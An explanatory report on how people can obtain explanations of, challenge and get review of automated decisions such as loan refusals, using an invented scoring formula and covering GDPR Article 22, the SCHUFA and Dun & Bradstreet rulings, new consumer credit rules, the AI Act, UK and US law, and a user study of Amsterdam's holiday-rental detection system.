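# Contesting Automated Decisions: Explanations, Reasons, Review and Correction

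## Explaining, justifying, contesting and revising a decision

An automated decision is a decision about a person that a computer system makes or that largely follows from the system's output. Banks use such systems to grant or refuse loans, employers to sift job applications, and welfare agencies to start or stop benefits. The decision subject is the person the decision is about. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system and has to answer for its decisions. Some systems apply rules that people wrote. Many others depend on machine learning, in which software fits a statistical model to records of past cases, and the deployer uses the model to predict something about a new case, such as whether a borrower will repay.

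A person who loses out from an automated decision may want to know why, object, and get the decision changed. Many sets of ethical principles now endorse the ability to contest such decisions, and European data protection law includes a right to contest some fully automated ones. In *Conceptualising Contestability*, Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) analysed 65 submissions to an Australian government consultation on AI ethics. They found agreement that contestability is about protecting individuals, but no consensus on what it is. This is partly because writers on the subject often use the words "explain", "justify", "contest" and "revise" loosely, although they refer to separate acts that call for different information.

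### An invented loan refusal

Suppose that a bank estimates each applicant's chance of repaying a loan with this formula:

Estimated repayment probability = 0.30 + 0.10 × monthly income in thousands of euros − 0.05 × missed payments in the last two years + 0.02 × years in the current job

The bank lends only if the result is above 0.50. An applicant earns €2,200 a month, has two missed payments on file and has spent two years in her job. Her score is 0.30 + 0.22 − 0.10 + 0.04 = 0.46, and the bank turns her down.

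One of the two missed payments belongs to another customer with the same name. The other is hers, but it fell due while she was in hospital. Removing either one from the file would raise her score to 0.51, which is enough for the loan, and removing both would raise it to 0.56. She knows none of this because she hasn't seen the formula or the records.

Real scoring models usually have more inputs and may be far too complicated to write on one line. This one is simple enough to check by hand, yet the applicant still can't effectively challenge the decision. So the obstacle here can't be the "black box" that people often blame, a model too complex for anyone to follow.

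### Explanation and justification

An explanation is an account of how a decision came about. The bank would explain its decision by telling her, "Your score was 0.46, and two missed payments took 0.10 off it." A justification is an account, based on reasons or norms, of why a decision is acceptable. The bank would justify its decision by telling her, "We refuse applicants who score 0.50 or less because a loan they cannot repay would harm them as well as us."

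In 2021, Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer distinguished explanation from justification in algorithmic decision systems. Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026) report their view in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*. An explanation transfers knowledge from the system to the person and is "descriptive and intrinsic" because it concerns the system itself. A justification is "normative and extrinsic" because nobody can judge whether an outcome is good without some reference outside the system, such as a legal or ethical norm. A perfectly accurate explanation can therefore describe an indefensible decision. For example, a bank could publish its exact formula without showing that it should count a hospital stay against anyone.

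Tajouri and colleagues keep the distinction but drop the requirement of an external norm. They treat a justification as an attempt to win the recipient's reasoned agreement, which fails if the recipient cannot accept the reasons. Their example is Parcoursup, the French national platform for university admissions. Its designers defend it as compliant with the law. Rejected applicants mostly do not dispute this, but object that good students deserve a place on the course of their choice. Regional education authorities receive around 23,000 appeals a year. The designers' defence counts as a justification by Henin and Le Métayer's test, but has not succeeded as one by Tajouri and colleagues' test.

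Agreement is a risky standard, though, because a persuasive justification can win it even when it is misleading. Tajouri and colleagues themselves give the example of a company that rejects job applicants from outside a wealthy neighbourhood and says it wants to support the local economy, when its real motive may be to keep poorer people out. A stated norm has the advantage of being fixed, so someone challenging a decision can hold the deployer to it whether or not she finds it persuasive.

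*Argumentation and explanation in the law* argues that justifying a legal decision and rationally explaining it differ in purpose rather than in meaning. Both set out reasons that prevail over opposing reasons. A speaker justifies the decision by endorsing those reasons and explains it by reporting that someone else endorsed them. This seems right for explanations that cite reasons, but it does not apply to an explanation made up of coefficients, which cites none.

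Some writers, including Huang and Grote (2026) in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, also use "justification" for the defence of a whole system, and they count a model's overall track record as part of that defence. Even if the bank showed that its formula predicts well across thousands of borrowers, that would not justify refusing this applicant because of a stranger's missed payment. *Transparency as design publicity* likewise points out that a deployer can defend using predictions that will often be wrong and still owe something to each person harmed by a wrong one.

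### Reasons, rules and weights

A normative reason is a fact that counts for or against an action. Leslie (2019), in *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety*, a guide for the public sector, explains "normative" as placing a moral demand on people to act as they ought to. Philosophers contrast normative reasons with motivating reasons. According to *Justifiability and AI*, motivating reasons explain an action from the agent's own perspective, whether or not they are good reasons. A loan officer who refuses an applicant because he dislikes her accent has a motivating reason but no normative one. The hospital stay is a normative reason against penalising the late payment, even if nobody at the bank knows about it.

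The formula represents a missed payment only by a weight, the number −0.05. In a trained model, software sets the weights so that the estimates fit what past borrowers did, and this weight would reflect that people with missed payments repaid less often. No one can tell from the weight why that pattern should count against a particular person, or when it should not.

A symbolic representation of reasons consists of statements, in words or in logic, that a person or a program can examine one at a time. Two examples are "A missed payment in the last two years counts against the applicant" and "A payment missed during a hospital stay does not count." Anyone who can read these statements can dispute one of them or ask which prevails when both apply. The formula has no input for hospital stays, so the bank would have to add one, collect the data and fit the weights again.

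Tajouri and colleagues give the example of a symbolic rule under which an income below 1,000 and more than one recent default lead to a high risk score and a denial. Software can extract such a rule from a model, or approximate it by observing which inputs produce which outputs. The resulting rule explains the decision by describing the model's behaviour, but it states a reason only if the deployer is prepared to defend it as a ground for refusing people. Writing reasons down also takes a lot of work. Henin and Le Métayer's tool, Algocate, produces evidence for and against a decision by reference to norms. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, call its approach sound in concept but hard to put into practice, because somebody must first specify all the decision norms in logic and rank the strength of the arguments.

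Kolarova and Schmude (2025) argue in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* that people need transparency about the rationale for a decision, as well as about the system, to contest it. Muralidharan and Savulescu go further and argue that understanding why a decision is correct helps people contest it more than seeing the algorithm's inner workings does. The loan case only partly supports this view. The applicant can't argue about the hospital payment without knowing what the bank takes a missed payment to show. But a rationale won't help her get the namesake's payment removed; for that, she needs to see her file.

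### Contestation and recourse

Contestation means challenging a decision as wrong, with the aim of having it reviewed and changed. The applicant contests if she tells the bank that one missed payment is not hers and asks for a new decision on the same application. Recourse means changing one's own circumstances to get a different decision next time, while accepting the present one as correct. She takes recourse if she wins a raise in her present job that lifts her pay above €2,600 a month, and then applies again. (Lawyers use "recourse" for the righting of a wrong, which is nearly the opposite.)

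Huang and Grote add that recourse is cooperative and contestation is adversarial. In recourse, the decision subject accepts the model's decision and asks for guidance. In contestation, she suspects an error, and the deployer may not want her to find it, because an error can damage trust in the deployer or expose it to liability. Advice that serves one purpose can therefore hinder the other. The advice to stay in her job and get a raise of a little over €400 a month is sound under the formula, and she could act on it, but it would leave a stranger's missed payment on her record.

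Huang and Grote distinguish evidence that is enough to trigger a review from evidence that is enough to overturn the decision. They define contestability by the lower standard, which requires that the decision subject receive information good enough to support a demand that the deployer reconsider or withdraw its decision. Lyons and colleagues also require avenues for lodging a challenge and a process for reviewing it. Alfrink et al. widen the idea again, to systems that stay open to human intervention throughout their life, including during design. The narrow definition helps in judging whether an explanation is useful to a challenger, but the wider conditions matter too, because information is of little use if nobody has to consider the challenge.

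Revision follows a successful challenge and can affect one decision or many. The bank could delete the namesake's payment and run the formula again, which would change one record and one decision. If it instead stopped counting payments missed in hospital, it would change a rule, and other applicants' results would change as well as hers.

### What a challenge can attack

Freiesleben and colleagues break a decision into parts, which shows where someone could object to it. The ideal bank would lend to exactly the people who will repay, but nobody can know in advance who they are. The next best option is to lend when the true probability p(x) that a person with characteristics x will repay exceeds a threshold τ, which sets how much risk of error the bank accepts. A real bank has only a model's estimate of that probability, p̂, and the characteristics on file, x̃, which may differ from the true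 ones. It lends when p̂(x̃) > τ. In the applicant's case, p̂(x̃) is 0.46 and τ is 0.50.

A challenge to a fact disputes the file x̃, for example by denying that a missed payment belongs to the person. A challenge to an inference accepts the file but disputes the prediction p̂. Someone with a steady job might argue that two missed payments are weaker evidence about their future than the formula assumes. A challenge to a rule disputes the norms, such as the threshold or the practice of counting missed payments whatever their cause. Freiesleben and colleagues leave challenges to norms aside and hold deployers to the principles they already profess, because they think most disputes end in negotiation rather than in court.

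The hospital payment does not fit neatly into this scheme because the applicant can object to its use on two grounds, and may well want to raise both. She can argue that a bill missed through illness is a poor predictor of later default, which is an objection to the inference and needs data to support it. She can also argue that a bank should not penalise people for being ill. That is an objection to the rule, so she has to appeal to a norm.

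She might also object to the decision being automated at all, arguing that no formula should settle the matter without a person's judgement. Correcting her file would not answer that objection. The Australian proposal that Lyons and colleagues studied covered this kind of objection by calling for a process to challenge "the use or output of the algorithm".

Objections to automation itself often come from many people together. In 2020 Ofqual, the exam regulator in the United Kingdom, used an algorithm to set students' final grades after the pandemic prevented exams. Pursuit's *What is the law when AI makes the ‘decisions’?* (2021) recounts that critics complained that students had no process for appealing their grades. After protests, teachers' assessments replaced the algorithm's results. A collective challenge like this one disputes a practice, while an individual challenge disputes one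 result, and success in one does not settle the other. Huang and Grote point out that a model can perform similarly across demographic groups and still discriminate against a particular person, and that it can harm a group unjustly without harming every member. The two kinds of challenge also draw on different sources of evidence. If the bank's software often confuses people who share a name, the applicant will see at most one stray payment, and only somebody with access to many files can see the pattern.

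### Who uses the account

Several parties may handle an account of the same decision, and they want to do different things with it.

| Party | What they want to do with the account |
|---|---|
| Decision subject | Learn why she lost, and decide whether to object and on what ground |
| Adviser or representative | Turn a grievance into a claim with evidence behind it |
| Reviewer, who reconsiders the decision | Check the facts and reasoning, then confirm or change the result |
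| Deployer | Defend sound decisions, find mistakes, limit cost and liability |
| Regulator | Judge whether the system as a whole keeps to the rules |
| Court | Test the decision against the law |

In *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, the decision-maker owes reasons to the decision subject, who judges whether they are adequate, and a sanction may follow if they are not. She will often need help judging them, and Huang and Grote allow for experts who interpret the information on her behalf. A reviewer also needs reasons in order to bear responsibility for the decision. In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) argue that a system that gives reasons is often the best way to ensure that someone can properly do so when a decision rests on its output.

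According to *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026), judges in American administrative law assess a public agency's action on the grounds the agency invoked when it acted, and they distrust reasons that turn up later. A private bank is not a public agency, but the same concern applies, because a justification written after the complaint arrives may have played no part in the refusal.

A single text is unlikely to suit everyone in the table. Tajouri and colleagues illustrate this with two accounts of a loan denial. The applicant's version mentions a missed card payment and a low income. The developers' version also warns that one of the model's error rates remains high for applicants under 30 with low but stable incomes. That warning would be useful to a 28-year-old applicant, but the applicant's version omits it.

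### Justified on paper

A decision has formal justifiability if it follows validly from recorded facts and stated rules, whether or not the decision subject can understand the derivation. The loan refusal is formally justifiable because the file shows two missed payments, the score of 0.46 is calculated correctly, and the rule requires a score above 0.50. An auditor who reran the calculation from the file would get the same score and have no reason to suspect that the file contained a namesake's records.

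Brandes found the same limit when testing automatic checks on invented records of decisions. A false record passed every check. The basic check, which compares a record with a template of required fields, even accepted a record that left the rule and the route of challenge blank. Better records would help, since nobody can contest an input or a rule that was never written down, but only if the applicant could obtain them, understand them and take her objection to someone with the power to act on it. Lyons and colleagues list cost, time and ignorance of one's legal rights among the barriers to appealing to a court.

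So a decision can be formally justifiable even if the person it concerns is unable to challenge it. The question is how wide that gap is in practice, and which explanations, records and procedures would narrow it.

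## Working out what the law owes the decision subject

A bank's duties to explain a refusal and look at the applicant's case again depend largely on where she lives and when it turned her down. In the European Union, the general rules come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, and newer rules on consumer credit and AI add to them. An adviser first has to establish whether the refusal is an automated decision in the legal sense, because the strongest rights in the GDPR exist only if it is.

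### When a decision counts as automated

Under Article 22(1) of the GDPR, a person has the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for her or affects her in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A deployer may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and protects her interests, or if she has explicitly consented.

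The word "solely" makes the legal category of automated decisions narrower than the everyday one, which tempts deployers to avoid the rules by having an employee sign off each result. This doesn't work if the employee merely rubber-stamps them. According to a lawyers' guide published by Mondaq, European regulators and some courts require meaningful human involvement before they treat a decision as falling outside Article 22. The guide adds that software can trigger these rules without using AI, so a one-line lending formula can qualify.

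When one company calculates a score and another acts on it, it is harder to say which of them made the decision, as in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German credit bureau that sells information about people's creditworthiness to banks, landlords and other businesses. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the weights, and argued that the bank had made the only decision. The bank would not have known how SCHUFA calculated the score, so if SCHUFA's argument had succeeded, the woman would have had nobody to ask about it.

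In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* summarises the test as whether a third party "draws strongly" on the score when it sets up, carries out or ends a contract with the person. The law firm Heuking (2026) infers that Article 22 now generally prohibits credit scoring unless a narrow exception applies.

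Whether a lender "draws strongly" on a score still has to be proved in each case, though, and the lender usually holds the evidence. German courts disagreed about who had to produce it. In June 2025 the appeal court in Nuremberg put the burden on the person. According to the headnotes published by Gesetze Bayern (2025), the Bavarian state's legal database, the court found that the credit bureau had no duty to help, because it could not see how its customers made decisions either. The court also asked whether the contract concerned an important area of the person's life and whether the service was unavailable elsewhere, even on clearly worse terms. Few people could meet that standard without the lender's cooperation.

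### Proving that the score was decisive

Four people asked SCHUFA in 2023 how it had calculated their scores, and the appeal court in Dresden ordered it to reveal how it weighted the main criteria. On 21 October 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice, its top civil court, overturned those orders. Reuters' *Schufa erzielt am BGH Teilerfolg über Auskunftspflicht* (2026) reports that it did so because the Dresden court had never established whether the claimants had suffered a disadvantage connected with their scores. The cases have gone back to Dresden for a new hearing.

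The judges also set out how a claimant can prove the connection. dpa-AFX's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) explains that she only has to show that SCHUFA sent a score to a company and that a decision against her, such as a loan refusal, followed soon after. The court then presumes that the score was decisive. SCHUFA can try to rebut the presumption, so the claimant's paperwork matters. *Neues Schufa-Urteil stärkt Schuldner* (2026) advises people to keep the application, the refusal, and a copy of their SCHUFA data showing who received which score and when.

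*SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) adds that the written reasons name six regional appeal courts that had demanded too much of consumers. That should make the new standard hard for lower courts to ignore. But in *Experte sagt, was die BGH-Entscheidung für Verbraucher bedeutet* (Berliner Morgenpost), Martin Baumann, a lawyer at the privacy organisation noyb, says consumers have no reason to celebrate. He objects that people must now show a significant disadvantage before they can use a right to information, which he thinks gradually erodes the right.

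His criticism has some force for people who want to check their score before applying for a loan or a flat. Berliner Zeitung's *Wann Sie eine Erklärung für Ihren Score verlangen können* (2026) confirms that people who have never been refused cannot rely on the ruling. For someone with a recent refusal letter, the presumption is a clear improvement on the Nuremberg approach. Rijo reports that the judges also doubted whether the right to an explanation covers the general score that SCHUFA calculates and gives only to the consumer. Excluding it would follow from the "draws strongly" test, since no lender sees that score.

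Austria's Supreme Administrative Court likewise ties the right to an explanation to Article 22. In a June 2026 ruling, reproduced by gesetzefinden.at (2026), it accepted that a credit report meets the requirement of a significant effect when it plays a decisive role in someone else's decision.

None of this restricts a person's ordinary right under Article 15 of the GDPR to a copy of the data an organisation holds about her. She can use that right without proving that anyone made an automated decision, so it is the easiest way to look for a factual mistake.

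### What the explanation must contain

Where Article 22 applies, Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and to information about the significance and expected consequences of the processing. For years it was unclear how much information that meant, until a dispute over a very small contract led to an answer.

An Austrian mobile operator refused to give a customer, CK, a €10-a-month phone contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Her credit score was in fact good, according to recent-ecl's *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, and an Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by failing to give her meaningful information, according to SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations*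 (2025). She still got no proper explanation, and the Vienna city administration, which was supposed to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had already told her enough. CK challenged that decision too, and in February 2022 the Vienna Administrative Court referred the matter to the CJEU. The CJEU gave its judgment in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (C-203/22), usually called Dun & Bradstreet Austria, in 2025.

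The CJEU held that the deployer must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every computational step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court suggested that a deployer might tell her the extent to which different data would have led to a different result. In its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the court wrote that the explanation "must enable the data subject to understand and challenge the automated decision".

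In CK's case, the court linked the right to an explanation with the rights in Article 22 to express a view and contest the decision, which are of little use to someone who doesn't know what she is contesting. This sets a demanding standard. An accurate general account of credit scoring would not have helped CK, who needed to know how a good score had led to a refusal. The court's test is therefore closer to contestability than to transparency for its own sake, but it does not require the deployer to justify its rules.

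Rijo describes the letters that the four claimants in the German SCHUFA cases received in 2023. Each listed the stored data and included a table of the scores sent to businesses over the previous twelve months, with dates, rating levels, probabilities that the person would meet her obligations, and a risk rating for each type of data. The federal judges considered the letters insufficient if the claimants turn out to have a right to an explanation. SCHUFA would then also have to explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed those ratings against one another. The judges also told the claimants to rewrite two parts of their requests that were too vague. An adviser drafting a request should therefore name the score, its recipient and the decision that followed.

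The Dutch data protection authority may go further. A Mondaq guide describes the authority's April 2026 consultation draft on the right to an explanation as one of the strictest positions so far. The draft suggests that deployers who use an opaque large language model to make decisions may find it practically impossible to comply. The guide's own advice is less strict. It argues that laws on automated decisions generally don't require perfect explainability, and that a business can still describe the data it used, the policies that governed the decision, the model's version, how it validated the model and what human review is available.

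Those items would help a regulator, but most of them describe the system rather than how it treated one person, and the CJEU asked for the procedure actually applied to her data. If a deployer cannot say how her data affected the outcome, a list of controls is unlikely to make up for that. The Dutch text is only a draft and binds nobody, but it seems closer to the judgment on this point.

### When secrecy can limit the explanation

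Deployers often object that an explanation would give away a trade secret. In Germany this objection used to succeed. According to a judgment of the Bayreuth regional court (Gesetze Bayern, 2025), the Federal Court of Justice treated SCHUFA's algorithms and weights as business secrets in 2014, and SCHUFA still refused to reveal them when people made requests under the GDPR.

The CJEU requires a deployer that believes an explanation would expose a trade secret to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests on both sides, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025). The deployer can no longer settle the matter by itself. The same procedure applies if the explanation would reveal other people's personal data. The CJEU also ruled out national laws, such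 as Austria's, that deny access as a general rule whenever a trade secret is at stake.

Germany's federal judges followed this in October 2026. Rijo reports that they rejected SCHUFA's general claim that explaining its weighting would reveal a protected algorithm. SCHUFA can still claim that a particular detail is secret, but it must justify that claim.

This is a real gain for decision subjects, but it has practical drawbacks. An authority may examine material that the person never sees, and if a payment that isn't hers appears only in those documents, she can't point out the error. She also has to wait while the authority weighs the competing interests. The conflict should be rarer than deployers suggest, because the CJEU doesn't require the explanation to include the full formula. A bank can tell an applicant that missed payments counted heavily against her, and how much difference one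 fewer would have made, without publishing its source code.

### What the person can demand next

An explanation only helps the person prepare a challenge. If the deployer relies on the contract or consent exception, Article 22(3) requires it to let her obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. If it relies on a national law instead, that law must protect her rights. Article 16 entitles her to have inaccurate data corrected, whether or not any decision was automated.

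The GDPR also gives the deployer one month from a person's request to tell her what it has done in response. The deployer can extend this by two months for complex cases. If it has done nothing, it must give its reasons and tell her that she can complain to the authority or go to court. She has no right to a favourable decision, and Article 22 does not require the reviewer to be independent of the deployer.

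### New rules for consumer credit

The EU has written more specific rights into its new Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225), which applies from 20 November 2026. Germany's law putting it into effect starts on the same day. The Bundesgesetzblatt (2026), the federal law gazette, contains the text. Its § 30(6) closely follows Article 18(8) of the directive. If a lender's check of creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data, the borrower can demand human intervention, which includes:

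- a clear explanation of the check, covering the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision;
- a chance to put her own point of view;
- a review by the lender of both the check and the decision on the loan.

Because the rules use the word "involves", a lender cannot avoid these duties by showing that a loan officer thought hard about the result, as it might under Article 22. The directive now also covers loans below €200, and iff (2026), a Hamburg institute that studies financial services, regards this extension as probably the directive's most important change.

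Germany's law also requires notice, which matters because people cannot use rights they don't know about. Under § 30(7), a lender that refuses a consumer loan after an automated check must say so. For ordinary consumer loans, it must also tell the applicant that she can have a human examine the case and explain how to contest the refusal. If it refused because of information from a credit bureau, it must pass that information on without delay, identify the database and list the categories of data it took into account. A lender that fails to give these notices commits an administrative offence.

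Other provisions apply before anyone seeks a loan. When a bureau enters loan arrears in its database, it must tell the consumer within 30 days. It must also have procedures for keeping its data accurate and for handling complaints about that data. A person whose file contains someone else's arrears might learn of the mistake from the notice, unless the bureau sends it to the person who is actually in arrears.

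A new § 37a gives credit scoring, on certain conditions, the legal authorisation that the first SCHUFA judgment had made necessary. Scores may not use age, sex, name, address data, social media data, or the flow of money through bank accounts. The ban on names is aimed at the calculation and presumably doesn't stop a bureau from using a name to match a payment to a file, which is where namesakes get confused. A bureau's score may take an unpaid debt into account only if the debt meets one of several tests. One test is met if the creditor sent two written reminders, at least four weeks have passed since the first, the creditor warned the debtor that a bureau might take the debt into account, and the debtor has not disputed it. Under that test, a person who disputes a debt early can keep it out of her score.

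On request, whoever produces the score must disclose the personal data and criteria used, the relative weight of those that influenced the score most, how informative the score is, and who received it. The person can also contest a decision based on the score and have a human decide. Reuters points out that under the new law, people can get this information even without a refusal. So from 20 November, much of the October ruling's argument about proof will matter mainly for older requests. Consumer associations will be able to seek injunctions against businesses that break these provisions, which spares individuals the cost of suing alone.

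### The AI Act and the plan to rewrite Article 22

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds another right. It covers decisions that a deployer bases on output from certain high-risk AI systems, including most systems for assessing creditworthiness. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that a person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. This right can apply even when a human made the final decision, so it covers some cases that Article 22 of the GDPR does not. It does not include human review, and it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

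The date from which Article 86 applies is uncertain. It was originally 2 August 2026, but the EU has since postponed the requirements for this group of high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review notes. The European Commission's November 2025 proposal for the postponement listed three sections of Chapter III of the Act, which contain the classification of high-risk systems and the duties of the companies that build and use them. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so a postponement of that scope, read literally, leaves it in force. A deployer could reply that a right concerning high-risk systems has nothing to apply to until the classification rules take effect. An adviser can cite Article 86 now but would be unwise to rest a case on it alone.

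The Commission also proposed in November 2025 to rewrite Article 22 of the GDPR, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The new version would list when deployers may make solely automated decisions, instead of beginning with a right not to be subject to them. It would also state that such a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it, which would settle a long argument about the contract exception in deployers' favour. The proposal would keep the rights to human intervention and contestation.

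The same package would let organisations refuse access requests that people abuse for purposes other than protecting their data. Depending on how authorities interpreted abuse, this could affect anyone who wants their file to get a decision changed. Loschelder's *Nicht alles hat Personenbezug* (March 2026) described the changes to the right of access as still under discussion. The German judges applied the existing articles in October.

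### The United Kingdom and the United States

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since loosened Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. Deployers may now rely on most legal grounds to make solely automated decisions with significant effects, though the old restrictions largely remain for sensitive data, such as health records. They must give people information about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The law now defines a decision as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved. A refused borrower therefore has roughly the same remedies as before, but fewer grounds for arguing that the lender should not have automated the decision.

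American credit law protects applicants who are refused credit, whether or not the decision was automated. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, the federal rule that implements it, a lender must tell an applicant within 30 days that it has turned her down, and either state the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. It isn't enough to say that she failed to reach the qualifying score. If the lender relied on a credit bureau's report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires it to name the bureau and tell her that she can get a free copy of the report and dispute mistakes in it.

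The American notice has the clear advantage of reaching people who would never have thought to make a formal request for information. But a lender can comply with a phrase such as "delinquent past or present credit obligations", without saying how much the missed payments mattered or why it counts them. Federal credit law also gives no general right to have a person reconsider the decision.

Several states have added rules on automated decisions that take effect in 2027. California's regulations apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in important matters such as employment and some financial services. Businesses will have to give notice before they use the technology, let people opt out in many cases, and explain on request how it worked and what result it produced about the person. A business does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal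 to a human reviewer with the authority to change the decision. Bank lending will often fall outside these rules because California's privacy statute exempts most data covered by federal financial privacy law.

Colorado's SB 26-189, which repealed and replaced the state's earlier AI act, applies more broadly. According to Mondaq, it can cover a system even if a person carries out a genuine and independent review, as long as the system's output materially influences the decision. Connecticut's Public Act 26-15 is similar but covers employment, so it would not help someone seeking a loan. Both states have avoided the argument over "solely" in European courts, but nobody yet knows how strictly their regulators will read "materially influences".

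The table compares the rules most likely to matter to somebody whom a lender has refused.

| Rule | Trigger | Content of the explanation | Right to human review | Starting date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | Solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects, including a score on which a lender draws strongly | Logic involved, significance and expected consequences | Yes | May 2018 |
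| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Credit check that involves automated processing of personal data | Logic and risks of the processing, and its effect on the decision | Yes | 20 November 2026 |
| German § 37a | Score predicting a person's behaviour or ability to pay, for use in contracts | Data, criteria, main weights, meaning of the score and its recipients | Yes | 20 November 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Decision based on output from a listed high-risk AI system, with serious effects | Role of the system and main elements of the decision | No | Originally 2 August 2026; effect of the postponement uncertain |
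| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision, and its logic on request | Yes | February 2026 |
| US credit denial notices | Refusal of credit, by a person or a machine | Specific principal reasons | No | In force |
| California's regulations | Technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in important matters | Purpose, logic and result for the person | Only where the business offers an appeal in place of an opt-out | 2027 |

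### The loan refusal under the EU rules

Suppose the bank in the invented case is German and rejects the applicant on 1 December 2026. Its formula alone produces the refusal, so Article 22 applies. She doesn't need the presumption from the SCHUFA ruling, because the bank both calculated the score and acted on it. If a loan officer had seriously weighed the score of 0.46 against other information, Article 22 might not apply, but she would keep her rights under § 30(6), since the check would still have involved automated processing. Article 86 of the AI Act would add little, and the bank might argue that a one-line formula isn't an AI system.

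The bank must tell her, without being asked, that it used automated processing, that she can have a person examine her case, and how to contest the refusal. If it refused her because of a credit bureau's report, it must also tell her what the bureau reported. If the missed payments come from the bank's own records, she has to ask for that information.

Suppose she asks, and the bank replies: "You have two missed payments on file. With one fewer, your score would have been 0.51 and we would have granted the loan." The reply identifies a decisive factor and shows what difference a change would have made, which is the kind of explanation that the CJEU suggested. But it does not give the date, amount and creditor for each payment, which she needs to discover that one of them belongs to a namesake. She should therefore request a copy of her data as well as an explanation of the score. The bank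 may hesitate to release another customer's details, but it can hardly refuse on that ground after counting the payment against her.

Once she spots the error, Article 16 obliges the bank to correct her file. Correcting the file does not by itself reopen the application, so she also has to ask for a review of the decision. A reviewer who runs the formula again on the corrected file will find that she qualifies.

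The payment she missed in hospital is harder to challenge, because the record is accurate and so Article 16 doesn't help. She can explain the circumstances, and the bank must review its decision, but none of these provisions obliges it to excuse a payment missed through illness. The bank may never have to answer this objection, because she would get her loan once her file was corrected. The formula would still deduct 0.05 from other applicants for each payment they missed in hospital.

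## Finding out what each party needs to know

A letter can satisfy the law and still leave out the detail that would let someone spot a mistake, such as the name of the creditor for each missed payment in the loan case. A deployer can find such gaps by asking people what they need before it designs a letter or an appeal. Developers of explanation software rarely do this. *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which only about 20% of methods for explaining machine learning had been tested in user studies.

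Early evidence on what each party needs to know came mostly from organisations. Lyons and colleagues analysed submissions to the Australian consultation, most of them from academics and companies. The submissions treated an explanation as a necessary step towards contesting a decision, but few described what it should contain, and none described in any detail how a person would lodge a challenge. Lyons and colleagues warned that the people most likely to suffer from automated decisions had little say in the consultation.

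### Asking people who might get the letter

In *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) asked people who could plausibly face an automated decision what they would need to know to contest it. Their example was a system that Amsterdam proposed in 2019 for detecting illegal holiday rentals. When a neighbour or a rental platform reports an address, a machine-learning model estimates the probability that the owner is letting it illegally, and officials use the estimate to decide whether to investigate. The pandemic delayed the project, and the city had still not used the system by January 2024.

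The researchers interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes for short stays, mostly in the Netherlands and Spain. They chose equal numbers with low, medium and high knowledge of AI. Each participant read a fictional news item about the system, then a letter in which their own city accused them of an illegal rental, mentioned a penalty of up to €21,750 and gave them six weeks to object by telephone. The interviewer asked what they would contest and how. After they answered, participants saw an information sheet on the system's purpose, data and model, with a list of the inputs that had raised their risk score. The street code had added 3.87, for example, and the entry for whether the report was anonymous had added 2.5.

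All the participants first wanted to know why the system had flagged them, because they needed the answer to understand their position. They might have broken the rules without realising it, had a licence that the city had overlooked, or never rented the home out at all. The list of inputs didn't help them work out which of these applied. One participant couldn't tell whether the city was alleging an illegal rental or merely reporting a probability, and asked to hear "the things I have actually missed". The complaint seems fair, because under the city's plan an official would investigate before deciding, yet neither the letter nor the sheet included any of the investigation's findings.

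The loan applicant has a similar problem, because a count of missed payments alone doesn't tell her whether the bank has overlooked a good excuse or confused her with someone else. Her case differs in that a credit score predicts something that hasn't happened yet, whereas whether a rental took place is a matter of fact. She can check the records behind the score but not the prediction itself. Yurrita and colleagues expect their findings to apply to other enforcement work by public bodies but caution against assuming that they apply elsewhere.

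### Needs that go beyond the result

Participants also wanted to challenge the system behind the result. Even those who knew little about AI questioned whether the city could lawfully use it, whether the policy behind the decision was appropriate, and whether the city had proper proof. People who knew more also asked about the data, to raise concerns about bias, discrimination and privacy. Generally, only those who had worked on fairness in AI wanted to dispute the weights, the model's robustness or how the city had developed it.

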